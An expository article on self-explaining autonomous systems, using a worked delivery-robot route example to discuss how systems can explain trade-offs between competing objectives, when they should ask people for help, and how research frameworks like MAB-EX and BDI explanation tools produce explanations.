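# Self-explaining autonomous systems: explaining decisions on request and asking people for help when objectives compete

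## What is required, and why competing objectives call for it

A self-explaining system is a technical system that explains its own behaviour while it runs. The idea comes from Organic Computing, a German research initiative in systems engineering whose members study machines and networks that change their own settings as conditions change. Traffic lights that learn to follow the flow of cars are a standard example. Engineers do not have to foresee every situation such a system will meet, so nobody can look up in the design documents why the lights at one junction stayed red for so long this morning.

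Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017) respond to this difficulty in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight* by requiring systems to be self-explaining. They write that Organic Computing leads to systems with more autonomy, but the human user must always keep ultimate control, even though she takes no part in detailed decisions. Because the system can make some decisions itself, it must be able to "reason about" them on request, and it "must ask for help". They add that this is often true when the system has to optimise several objectives at once.

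The entry makes four different kinds of claim. Ultimate control concerns authority, meaning that a person can overrule whatever the system decides. Freedom of decision describes how engineers build these systems. Reasoning on request is a duty that begins when a person asks the system a question. Asking for help begins with the system, which has to detect that it lacks something a person could supply.

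A system can have some of these without the rest. An emergency stop button gives a person ultimate control over a robot but no insight into it, so with only the button she has little basis for deciding whether to halt the robot or let it carry on. Tomforde and colleagues presumably want control that a person can exercise with some judgement. For that, she needs to know what the system gave up and what it gained in return, and the system needs information about what she would have wanted.

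The entry's wording is ambiguous in two places. A program could "reason about" a decision without telling anyone, and only the entry's heading makes clear that someone is meant to hear the result. The entry also says that "this" is often true when there are several objectives, but "this" could refer to asking for help alone or to explaining as well. A small numerical example later supports both readings.

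### Where the freedom comes from

Organic Computing goes back to a workshop that the German Computer Science Society held in November 2002, and the German Research Foundation funded a priority programme on it from 2005 to 2011. Its motto is to move design-time decisions into runtime, which means from when engineers build a system to when the system does its work. In conventional engineering, a team decides beforehand how a machine will react to each condition it may meet. Tomforde and colleagues think this stops working once systems are closely connected and their surroundings keep changing, because no team can list all the conditions. So the engineers leave some decisions to the system, which typically has to learn what works.

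Tomforde and colleagues say that organic systems should return to an acceptable level of performance more quickly than conventional ones after a disturbance, but insist that they are not generally faster or better at deciding.

An organic system has a productive part, which does the system's main job, and a part that adapts the productive one. Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer (2015), in *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing*, illustrate this with a heated room. The heater, with its temperature sensors and a simple control loop, is the productive part. An observer receives the same sensor readings, collects data on the heater's performance, makes predictions and sends a description of the situation to a controller, which compares it with the user's goal. If the two do not match, the controller plans a change in a sandbox, separate from the real heater, and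 then alters the heater's settings. If both the observer and the controller fail, the heater still works, but less well.

*Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems* (Gill, 2018) summarises a version of the controller with two layers. The first looks through its stock of rules for one that fits the situation. If none fits, it applies the most promising similar rule while the second layer uses a simulation to search for a new one and adds it to the stock. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, and in an organic system the policy can change while the system runs. If a tenant asks why her room is cold, the explanation may therefore have to include a rule that the system added after the landlord installed the heating.

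Tomforde and colleagues use a scale that runs from total autonomy, where nobody outside the system exerts any control, to no autonomy, where all control comes from outside. They want a system between these extremes, one that makes local decisions itself but still lets the user intervene. Kantert and colleagues add that the user's goal can change during operation, so the user's role continues after the system is switched on.

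Kantert and colleagues also acknowledge that, because an organic system reaches its goal without an explicit analytic model, engineers cannot write down a specific law for its control or prove that it will behave well. They reply that such systems demonstrably work well in changing environments. Even if they do, a good average record is of little use to someone who wants to know what happened in a particular failure. When engineers cannot prove in advance that a system will behave well, people have to rely more on explanations given afterwards.

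### An old item on the list

None of this was new in 2017. Müller-Schloer, von der Malsburg and Würtz (2004), in *Organic Computing*, a short article in German, had already defined an organic computer as self-configuring, self-optimising, self-healing, self-explaining and self-protecting. "Self-explaining" appears again in the definition that Bellman, Hinchey and colleagues gave at a seminar on "controlled self-organisation" (*08141 Abstracts Collection*, 2008).

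The three also argued briefly in their 2004 article that a self-organising system should be self-explaining, because the developer responsible for it must retain insight into it and the means to control it. They remarked that an artificial neural network, for instance, is not self-explaining. Elsewhere in the article, they gave the example of a learning traffic-light controller that might come up with the idea of turning all four lights at a crossing green, which nobody may let it try. They saw a basic contradiction between top-down control and inventive behaviour from below, and said it was not yet clear how to reconcile the two.

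In the 2004 article, the developer needs the insight, whereas in the 2017 article it is the user, who did not build the system and may not know what an observer is. The 2017 article also adds asking people for help, which the 2004 paragraph does not mention. The traffic-light example does not require such help. Turning all four lights green is wrong on any view of what traffic lights are for, so a fixed rule against it is enough. Asking a person becomes useful when several courses of action are permissible and reasonable people would choose differently among them.

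### Explaining as against disclosing

Here, an explanation is an answer to someone's question about why a system did something, in a form that person can use. Transparency is weaker. A company that publishes its source code, or a robot that logs every sensor reading, is transparent, but the reader still has to work out the reason for a decision from the code or the log. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026), a literature review that traces the term to the 2017 paper, treats such disclosure as passive because it leaves understanding to the user.

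*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports a judgment of 27 February 2025 on explaining automated decisions. A mobile telephone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The customer wanted to know how the assessment had been made. The court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court suggested that one suitable way may be to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result.

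The judgment concerns personal data, and applying it to a robot in a corridor would be a stretch. But it is a helpful statement of what an explanation has to do. An explanation must address the specific decision that affected the person and describe what actually produced it. A plausible story made up afterwards would not meet the court's standard, however easy it was to follow.

The case also shows the difference between explaining a decision and explaining a model. An explanation of the whole model covers what the system can do and where its limits lie, for example that this robot plans routes by adding up delays and disturbances and cannot climb stairs. Explaining a decision means accounting for one act at a particular time, such as the robot's taking the long way round at twenty to eleven. Someone could know how the route planner works and still not know why it sent the robot past her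 desk. Beyer and colleagues count only explanations of behaviour as self-explanation, though knowledge of the model may provide useful background. The 2017 requirement fits this view, since it is the system's decisions that the user may question.

### A robot with four routes

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel through a large building and can choose from four routes. It has two objectives, which are quantities that a system tries to make large or small. This robot tries to minimize both the minutes the trip takes and the number of people it disturbs by making them step aside or stop what they are doing.

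| Route | Minutes | People disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 7 |
| D | 11 | 5 |

The robot can rule out route D because B takes one minute less and disturbs two fewer people. Nobody who cares only about time and disturbance has a reason to prefer D. If the user asks why the robot did not take D, the table's rows for B and D are a complete answer.

Of the other three routes, A is the fastest and disturbs the most people, B is the slowest and disturbs the fewest, and C lies between them on both. Switching between any two of them improves one objective and worsens the other. An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A, B and C meet this definition, but D does not.

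To choose among them the robot needs some way of setting minutes against people. The commonest method is to add the two up with a weight, a number that expresses how much one objective counts against the other. Call the weight w and let it lie between 0 and 1:

cost = w × minutes + (1 − w) × disturbances

The robot takes the route with the lowest cost. The cost depends only on time when w = 1 and only on the people when w = 0. Route A has a cost of 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w, and route B has a cost of 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w. These are equal at w = 0.6, so the robot takes B when w is below 0.6 and A when w is above it.

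| Route | Cost | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 − 3w | 8.1 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| B | 3 + 7w | 5.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| C | 7 + w | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| D | 5 + 6w | 6.8 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 10.4 |

(Route C is never the cheapest, though it is Pareto-optimal, an oddity of weighted sums that matters for finding out what people want and that comes up again in that connection.)

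An explanation meant for a person should give the rate of exchange between the objectives rather than the weight, because a weight of 0.6 means little to someone who has never seen the formula. The rate of exchange is w / (1 − w), which at the switching point is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so one minute counts for as much as one and a half disturbances. The table of routes gives the same figure, since going from B to A saves four minutes and disturbs six more people, and 6 / 4 = 1.5. The weight also depends on the unit of time. If the robot measured time in seconds, the switching weight would drop to about 0.024, but the exchange of four minutes for six people would stay the same.

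### What the explanation has to contain

With w = 0.5, the robot takes route B. Someone waiting for the parcel might ask why it did not take route A, which is faster. The robot could truthfully reply that A's total cost is 1.0 higher, but that answer would be almost useless to them.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) concludes that combining objectives into a single score removes information people need to judge a system. Its example is a household robot that has run into a vase and broken it. When asked why it did not swerve, a system that keeps only the overall score can answer that swerving would have reduced value by 3.451. A system that keeps its objectives separate could answer that swerving would have cut the risk to the vase to practically zero but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%.

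A person can disagree with the second answer in two ways. She may think the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, which would be an error of estimation. Or she may accept the estimate but think saving the vase was worth such a small risk of inconveniencing the dog, which would be an error in how the robot valued the outcomes.

A person may object to the delivery robot's choice because it has a fact wrong or because it gives the objectives the wrong weights, and the two require different corrections. Suppose the robot explains that route A would save four minutes but disturb nine people instead of three, and that it counts one minute as equal to one disturbance. The person waiting may know that five of those nine are away at a meeting. Route A would then disturb only four people, its cost at w = 0.5 would fall from 7.5 to 5.0, and the robot should have taken it. This corrects the robot's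 count without changing anyone's preferences. Alternatively, she may accept the count but say that this parcel is urgent. Raising w to 0.7 would reflect that urgency and also lead the robot to choose route A.

Either correction gets her the parcel sooner today, but the two would affect later deliveries differently. If she raises the weight to make up for a bad count, the robot will disturb people on other routes, where its counts were accurate, to save minutes she does not care about. She could not have told from the figure of 1.0 alone which correction she needed.

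So an explanation of the choice between A and B has to include the weight, or the rate of exchange it implies. The explanation also needs the times and headcounts, but these are the same whichever route the robot takes, so they cannot explain the choice by themselves. The weight need not be exact. Every value below 0.6 leads to B, so it is enough to say that the robot counts a minute as less than one and a half disturbances. An explanation needs this information because the objectives compete, whereas the choice between B and D is a plain comparison of better and worse and can be explained without any weight.

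### Why not settle the weight beforehand?

The robot also has a reason to ask people for help, because no sensor can measure w. However carefully it times its trips and counts people, it can't learn from those measurements how many interruptions a saved minute is worth to the people in the building. If it doesn't know, it can ask someone who does, or it can guess.

An engineer can sometimes reasonably take the simpler approach of picking a sensible weight when building the robot and leaving it fixed. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making (2014)* describes a "known weights" case, in which the weights are available at the time of planning. The method then produces a single policy, which the system carries out without anyone having to make a later choice. Such a robot would still need to include the weight when explaining its decisions, but it would not need to ask people for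 it.

Hayes and colleagues think designers adopt this solution far too readily. In the usual workflow, as they describe it, an engineer assigns rewards and penalties to events, runs the system, observes its behaviour, and adjusts the numbers until that behaviour seems acceptable. One problem is that the engineer sees only the few combinations she happens to try. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of the same machine, a wet clutch that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first combined these aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The second examined the policies produced by several ways of valuing speed and smoothness, and some were better than those the first had reported.

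Outcomes also do not change in proportion to the weights. Hayes and colleagues point out that an engineer who wants to double a power plant's output cannot just double the reward for power. The four routes are an extreme example. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.59 does not change the robot's behaviour, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 cuts the trip from ten minutes to six and triples the number of people disturbed. An engineer who chose 0.61 because it looked moderate would unknowingly have made an important decision for the people in the corridor.

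Hayes and colleagues also object that engineers can end up making decisions that belong to others. In their example of a water reservoir, a government should decide how to weigh a flood against a poor harvest, and an engineer who writes the penalties into a program has in effect made that decision for it. The delivery robot raises the same problem with lower stakes. This is relevant to what Tomforde and colleagues say about ultimate control, because a user who can stop the robot, but had no say in how it weighs disturbing her colleagues against delivering her parcels, has less control than she may think.

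There are also cases in which nobody could fix the weight beforehand. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making (2019)* distinguishes two of them. In the first, the weights exist but are not available yet, as when they depend on market prices that may change before the planning is finished. In the second, which the survey calls decision support, the user never has an explicit formula for her preferences and picks from a prepared set of policies according to whatever she cares about. Most people who receive parcels are surely in the second position. They could not give a robot a value of w, but they might well know which route they prefer if they saw A and B side by side. The 2014 survey notes that presenting the alternatives before asking for preferences is standard practice in decision analysis.

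Finally, people change their minds. Hayes and colleagues mention a commuter who weighs time against cost differently than usual on the day of an important meeting. The 2014 survey similarly notes that if the weights vary over time, a system that plans while it operates may not yet know which ones will apply to the step it is planning. Organic systems are of this type. Their designers wanted decisions moved to runtime because conditions change, including the user's priorities.

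### From a reason to a duty

This meets most of the explanation part of the 2017 requirement, at least when the user asks. If the robot chose among Pareto-optimal routes and its reply leaves out the trade-off, the reply omits the reason for the choice.

A system that does not know the weight has a reason to ask, but the argument does not establish that it must. That reason can be outweighed, and sometimes it disappears. A robot that knows only that w lies between 0.7 and 0.9 will take route A whatever the exact value, so it has no need to ask. If w might be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, the range includes the switching point and an answer could change the route. Whether to interrupt someone then depends on how valuable the answer is and how disruptive the interruption would be, which is part of the question of when a system should ask. A robot could also take a default route and let people object,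 which demands less of them than asking and still leaves the user in charge to some extent.

Such questions can also arise without competing objectives. For example, the robot might need to know whether a door is locked, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Tomforde and colleagues were therefore right to hedge with "often".

The entry gives no method for explaining decisions or asking for help. The requirement takes up three sentences after an opening remark about growing autonomy. There is no description of what a good explanation would contain, or of how a system could tell that it needs help. The article closes with a list of directions for future work, from optimisation at runtime to trust among cooperating systems, but the list includes neither explaining nor asking for help.

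Tomforde and colleagues prefer the term self-improvement to self-optimisation, because real systems have limited time and knowledge and must often settle for a solution that is good enough. This makes explanation harder, because a robot built on that principle may not have considered every route. If someone asks why it did not use a fifth corridor, the honest answer could be that it never considered that corridor, which has nothing to do with how it weighted its objectives.

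They state that organic systems have to learn highly autonomously and that continuous feedback from users is not an option. Yet the same systems must ask for help, and a system can meet both demands only by asking few questions. One that asked about every trip would satisfy the entry on self-explanation but defeat the purpose of building an organic system.

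## How a system turns its records into an explanation

The 2017 entry requires a system to reason about its decisions on request but doesn't describe how. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a procedure with four steps: monitor, analyse, build and explain (MAB-EX). Cyber-physical systems use software to control physical parts, and include cars, smart factories and delivery robots.

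MAB-EX is a variation on a loop that IBM devised for self-adaptive systems, which change their own settings or structure while running. IBM's loop monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses whether something needs to change, plans the change and executes it. Blumreiter and colleagues keep the monitoring and analysis but replace planning and execution with building and delivering an explanation. Engineers can add the loop to any computing system, even one that is not self-adaptive.

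### One delivery, step by step

Suppose the robot takes route B at 10:40, with w = 0.5, and the person waiting for the parcel asks why it did not take the faster route A.

The robot has to base its answer on what it recorded while monitoring. Blumreiter and colleagues propose logging sensor readings and the controller's commands, and possibly the robot's exchanges with users and its earlier explanations. They also suggest watching the recipient's face to see whether an answer satisfied her. For the delivery robot, these records would include a count of people in each corridor and the command to take B. They may not include the estimates for the rejected routes or the weight used at the time. Someone has to decide to log those too, or the robot could report that it took B but not what it gave up.

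In the analysis step, the robot works out whether anyone needs an explanation, and of what. Here the person has asked, so it only has to interpret her question. If nobody asks, it can look for departures from its usual behaviour, odd sensor readings or a sudden change in how people use it. It can also search the command history for sequences that achieve nothing, such as commands that contradict each other. Some departures need no explanation. If a user marked the parcel as urgent and the robot now takes A instead of its usual B, she presumably expects the change. Blumreiter and colleagues want the system to check for such causes.

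To build the explanation, the robot consults an explanation model, which is a model of its own behaviour that links events to the reactions they cause. The simplest version is a tree. Its root is something a person can observe, such as "the robot takes route B". Each branch holds a possible reason, a condition that the robot can check against its records, and a sentence to use if the condition is met. Branches further down give more detail. One branch for route B might be that route A is blocked. Another might be that A would disturb too many people for the time it saves, with the condition

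(minutes B − minutes A) × w / (1 − w) < disturbances A − disturbances B

With w = 0.5 the left side is 4 and the right side is 6, so the robot can use that branch's sentence.

Engineers can add such a tree at any time, because it only reads the robot's variables and doesn't change the rest of the program. But they have to write it by hand, and it can contain only the reasons they thought of in advance. Blumreiter and colleagues count the tree's independence from the program as an advantage, but it also means that the tree finds reasons that could account for the behaviour, which may not be the ones that produced it. If corridor A is both blocked and crowded, the robot might mention the crowd even though its planner had already ruled out A because of the blockage. That answer would be plausible but not faithful, because a faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision.

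Their other approach uses a model of behaviour that a computer can run. In their example, roadworks have narrowed a street, and a control unit tells each approaching car to pass or to stop. It stops a driver whose lane looks free. Each rule in the model has a written reason, and the system explains the order by combining the reasons for the rules that led to it. It tells the driver that other cars are coming from the opposite side and that a priority vehicle has registered. If she asks why there is a priority vehicle, the system searches back through past states until it finds when an emergency vehicle registered. It could also run the model forward to tell her when she may go.

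Engineers can generate explanations from the same rules that the control program uses, so the reasons given come from the rules that produced the behaviour. Blumreiter and colleagues leave open how to explain why something did not happen. For example, the person waiting for the parcel wants to know why the system did not choose route A.

Engineers can reduce the manual work by extracting an explanation model from the formal models they already have. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) describes a process for doing this and demonstrates it on a controller that steers cars through turns at intersections.

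In the last step, the system converts its result from an internal format into one the recipient can use. It consults a recipient model, which describes the format and level of detail that a person or group prefers. The person waiting might hear that route A would have saved four minutes but disturbed six more people, and that the robot counts a minute as less than one and a half disturbances. An engineer might get the weight, the costs of 7.5 for A and 6.5 for B, and the time and source of each headcount, because she may suspect a faulty camera.

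A learning component keeps both models up to date. If the robot does something its explanation model does not cover, it cannot explain the action right away. It can learn the cause from data or ask an expert, and then answer the next time. If a person keeps asking follow-up questions, the system can infer that she wants more detail.

Blumreiter and colleagues illustrated their framework with sketches and did not test it on users. Six years later, in a student thesis on the framework, Leue (2025) still described it as fairly coarsely defined.

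### Who the explanation is for

A log that explains a decision to one person can be useless to another. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports on a seminar where a working group tried to build this into a definition. In the group's example, a navigation system takes a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because there has been an accident in between. The log of traffic messages would explain this to an engineer, but the average driver needs the same information as a symbol on the map or a short text.

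Under the group's definition, a representation of some information explains a matter to a target group if any representative member of the target group would come to understand the matter by working through it. "Representative" means having the background knowledge that is normal for the target group, so a map can still explain something to drivers even if one of them cannot read maps. The group concedes that a critic could say this only replaces "explain" with "understand", a word it leaves to psychology to define.

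*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) calls a system self-explainable only with respect to a particular matter and target group. Even a simple machine can have quite different target groups. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses the example of a smart coffee machine, whose explanations might go to consumers, maintenance workers or software developers. The paper also counts the machine's surroundings as part of an explanation's context if they influence the machine's behaviour. For a delivery robot, these would include the doors and lifts.

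*Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems* (Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler, 2022) includes the recipient in its mathematical account of explanation. As Beyer and colleagues summarise it, an explanation is an update to the recipient's knowledge base, the set of statements from which the recipient draws conclusions. The recipient can be a person or another machine.

Suppose the person waiting knows only that A takes six minutes and B takes ten. She would expect the robot to take A. If she then learns both headcounts and the robot's rate of exchange, she can work out that it had to prefer B. An engineer who set that rate needs only the headcounts. The same information explains nothing to someone who already knows all of it. The idea also applies to machines. If the robot tells a second robot that there are nine people in corridor A, the second robot can take them into account when it plans its own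 trip.

But an update can be false. If the robot falsely claimed that corridor A was closed, B would also look like the obvious choice. Defining an explanation only by its effect on the addressee is therefore incomplete, because the user also needs its content to come from the decision itself.

An earlier paper deals with that half. Fey and Drechsler, in *Self-Explaining Digital Systems*, define an explanation by causes and effects inside the machine, and their definition does not mention a recipient at all. An explanation is a record of the form

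e = (a, t, R, A, T)

Here a is an action and t is a unique tag for it, such as the time. R is the set of requirements in the specification that led to the action, A is the set of earlier actions that led to it, and T holds their tags. Each earlier action has its own record, so a reader can follow the chain back until it ends in requirements and outside inputs. A system is self-explaining if it produces a complete chain for every output an observer can see.

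For the delivery robot, the action a would be taking route B, and the time t would be 10:40. R would contain the requirement to take the lowest-cost route, and A would contain the calculation of the four costs. The chain would then lead back to the cameras and to whoever entered the weight. When an action has several possible causes, Fey and Drechsler require the system to determine at run time which one applied. This would resolve the case of the corridor that is both blocked and crowded.

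The scheme was applied to the controller of a small robot that moves towards noise when its battery is strong and towards light when it is not, and turns away from whatever it bumps into. A small memory beside each module of the circuit stores the causes of that module's actions. The designer has to write into each module which causes go with which actions. This robot never faces a trade-off, because its specification determines which rule takes priority.

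### Answers from recorded reasoning

A chain of causes works well for explaining a circuit, but a program that plans or pursues explicit goals can record something closer to what people mean by a reason.

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, consider agents that carry out instructions with little contact and account for themselves afterwards, like a military robot that reports back to its supervisor. They want such an agent to explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each. It should also be able to report what it did in as much detail as the listener wants, and to explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. Its explanations should be in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

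To explain its decisions, the agent needs what Langley and colleagues call an episodic memory. It stores the states, actions and values that the agent considered, along with its reasons for selecting some options over others. A log of sensor readings and commands leaves this information out. A delivery robot that keeps all four rows of its route table and the weight can answer questions about routes A, C or D. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all the abilities on their list, though they thought much of the necessary technology already existed in separate fields.

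In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues built a working prototype for a narrower purpose, explaining the actions of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent is a program with explicit beliefs about its surroundings and explicit goals. Its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, together with its plans for reaching them. Each plan has a trigger, such as a new goal, and a condition that the agent must believe is true before using the plan.

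While the agent runs, the prototype records events such as a change of belief, the selection of a plan or the execution of an action. A user can pick an action and ask why the agent performed it. The prototype searches backwards for the most recent event that accounts for the action, which is the selection of a plan containing it. It explains that the agent selected the plan because a particular event triggered it and the agent believed the plan's condition was true. By default the answer stops there, because end users rarely want more, but the user can click on parts of it to go further back, even to the start of the program.

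Because an agent may work on several intentions at once, the prototype numbers them and follows only the events that belong to the relevant intention. A dictionary written for each application translates program terms into wording closer to English.

The most realistic trial used a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing its path according to the wind and a tolerance for risk. The program's developers confirmed that the explanations would be useful to their expert users. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the developers already know the program. Koeman and colleagues say they have not formally evaluated the prototype, and it cannot yet answer questions about why the agent did *not* do something.

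When objectives compete, an explanation can leave out why the system chose one option over another. In Gwendolen, the programming language that Koeman and colleagues used, an agent with several usable plans takes by default the one that comes first in the program. Suppose a programmer has listed the plan for route B above the plan for route A because B is quieter, and both corridors are open. Asked why it took B, the robot would answer that it had a parcel to deliver and that B was open. This is true, but it applies equally to A. The answer omits the programmer's preference for quiet corridors, which decided the choice, because the program records that preference only as the order of the two plans.

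Tracing behaviour back to requirements has a similar gap, because it doesn't show why one requirement prevailed over another. Beyer and colleagues describe a purely conceptual 2012 proposal by Nelly Bencomo and her colleagues, in which a system uses a model of its goals to link each behaviour to the requirement it came from. Developers could then see how a requirement gives rise to behaviour that nobody anticipated. But if a delivery robot is required both to be quick and to avoid disturbing people, route A traces back to the first requirement and route B to the second, so the method could account for whichever route the robot took.

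Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, fill this gap by adding preferences. They borrow the psychologist Bertram Malle's term "valuings" for reasons that directly express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. In their example, an academic called Jo wants coffee while visiting another university. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, and he needs a staff card to get it. His colleague Ann has good free coffee in her office, and a shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee.

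An explanation of why Jo went to the shop has up to three parts: the condition that made the shop possible (he had money), the conditions that ruled out other options (Ann was not in), and his preference among the options still open (he likes the shop's coffee better than the kitchen's). All four of the delivery robot's routes are open, so only the preference explains its choice.

However, the sentences their program generates do not always include the trade-off. In one version of the example, quality and price are equally important and distance matters less. The program then explains the choice of shop by its better quality and shorter distance, but omits that its coffee costs the most. The explanation for another case is better because it includes the drawback, that Jo took worse coffee in exchange for a lower price and a shorter distance. It still omits how much cheaper the coffee had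 to be. For the robot, the equivalent would be how many minutes one disturbance is worth.

People seem to want preferences in their explanations. Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 participants to rank five explanations of a coffee choice. Participants ranked two explanations highest: one combined a preference with beliefs, and the other gave a concrete comparison, such as that this coffee is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Explanations that gave only beliefs, or a goal and beliefs, ranked lower. In a second survey, about a software assistant, including valuings was the factor most strongly associated with a high rank. Winikoff and Sidorenko also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*. The surveys measured which explanations people liked, and people may like an explanation that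 teaches them little.

### Where a trace fails

All these methods depend on what somebody thought to record. Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, imagines an investigator who asks a self-driving car why it did not stop for a pedestrian. The car replies that another car was close behind and that it had no alternative manoeuvre. After more questions, the investigator learns that the image-processing module had not recognised the pedestrian as human, because the packages he was carrying hid him. The part of the car that weighed up the collisions may have reasoned correctly from a false premise, and a record of that part alone would have shown no fault.

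Winikoff therefore proposes a recorder for each component, with references between the records. The delivery robot needs these too. If its camera has counted coats on a rack as people, the planner's record will show a sensible decision to avoid nine disturbances, but not the camera's mistake.

Questions about what a system did not do are harder to answer, because the system must have recorded the options it passed over. Winikoff suggests that, without such a record, the explaining program could go back to the component and explore what the component might have done. But a self-adaptive system may have changed its rules since the decision, in which case the program could explain a decision the system never made. For BDI agents, Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* recovers some of the missing options by combining the trace with the triggers and conditions of the plans in the agent's program.

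Recording everything doesn't solve the problem either. Winikoff warns that a complete trace could be very large, and Koeman and colleagues note that detailed logging can slow a program down considerably. They save space by storing only the changes in the agent's state, from which a computer can reconstruct the rest, but the trace is still hard to read. In their sample, a robot adopting a single goal, to be holding rubble, takes seven entries, even after translation into English, so the trace of a day's deliveries would be too long for anyone to want to read.

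Every explanation has to leave out part of the trace, and that part may contain what the person needed. Koeman and colleagues end the explanation at the point where the agent selected its plan, which is sensible when the plan's condition is the reason for the action. When objectives compete, the explanation should continue until it reaches the weight given to each objective.

A recorded trace is also unreliable if someone with access to it has altered it. Winikoff raises the possibility of tampering and suggests separate hardware or encryption to guard against it. This protection would matter more to someone investigating a collision than to someone whose parcel was four minutes late.

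### When to explain

A system can explain itself continuously, on request, or when it detects something unusual. Beyer and colleagues point out that continuous output guarantees that an explanation is available when a person needs it, but that people may overlook the important parts because there is so much of it. The simplest filter is to wait for a request, since people ask only when they don't understand something, but they can't ask about what they haven't noticed.

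Anomaly detection is supposed to deal with this. For example, Beyer and colleagues describe a plan by Ghassan Al-Falouji and colleagues for an autonomous passenger ferry that has to earn the trust of both passengers and operators. The ferry would first detect an anomaly in its own behaviour, then use causal learning, which tries to tell real causes from mere correlations, and generate an explanation with added context such as the time. The review by Beyer and colleagues is itself part of CAPTN X-FERRY, a German project on self-explanation for an autonomous ferry.

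However, anomalies are a poor guide to trade-offs. With w = 0.5, the delivery robot takes route B every time the corridors look the same. A detector would never report this because it isn't unusual, and the people waiting would lose four minutes on every delivery without learning that someone had chosen this for them. If the weight then rose just past 0.6, the robot would switch to route A and the detector would probably report the change, even though the robot had been trading off the same objectives all along. A better trigger might be a close decision, or one that leaves somebody much worse off, whether or not it is unusual.

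Legal rights to an explanation also work on request, but the duty to explain falls on an organisation rather than on the system. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the company or authority that uses the system, when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A clerk can do this even if the system cannot explain itself, and buying a self-explaining system is not by itself enough to meet the duty. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the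 Act from those duties but relies on the same classification of systems, so it is unclear whether anyone can already invoke it.

### How far the field has got

For a review published in June 2026, Beyer and colleagues searched four databases in April 2025 for publications since 2000 and found 507. They kept 154 after reading titles and abstracts, and 105 after reading the full texts. Only 56 of the 105 defined explainability, even implicitly.

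They define self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. An explanation must include the important features of the situation, at least one reason and the resulting behaviour. They use "runtime" broadly to include explanations given during the act, shortly afterwards or in a long investigation of a failure. By this definition, 24 of the 105 publications concern self-explaining systems.

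The review's search required a word such as "self-explaining", "self-diagnosing" or "self-reflecting", and the 24 include neither the work of Langley and colleagues nor the "why did you do that?" button. The review is a good guide to systems described in these terms, but it probably undercounts systems that do the same thing under other names.

Beyer and colleagues also rank systems on six levels, modeled on the levels of autonomy. Each level includes the abilities of those below it.

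| Level | Name | What the delivery robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | Deliver parcels without giving reasons |
| 1 | Explainability ("SX-ready") | Give its reason for taking B if someone asks |
| 2 | Self-explainability | Recognise that the choice needs explaining and explain it unasked |
| 3 | Target-specific | Give the person waiting and the engineer different explanations |
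| 4 | Adaptable | Adjust to each person's needs and elaborate when she asks |
| 5 | Full | Explain everything it did, does, will do or would do, to everyone concerned |

No system built so far gets past level 2. The review counts 24 works as self-explaining, but its summary table puts only five built systems at level 2, which it calls self-explainability, and eight at level 1. The other eleven works are concepts, and their levels describe what the researchers hope to achieve. One of the five systems at level 2 uses a neural network to detect anomalies in a model car's behaviour and assigns each anomaly to one of the causes it was trained on.

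The review is inconsistent about the most ambitious concept, MAB-EX. According to its text, only MAB-EX reaches level 4, and only in concept. Its table rates MAB-EX at level 3 and instead gives level 4 to *Towards Self-Explaining Digital Systems*, in which Drechsler, Lüth and colleagues proposed an early version of the cause-and-effect chains. The text is more likely to be right, because MAB-EX includes follow-up questions and learns what each recipient prefers, as level 4 requires, while the review credits Drechsler and colleagues mainly with an intention to serve different audiences. The two works are next to each other in the table, so their ratings may have been swapped.

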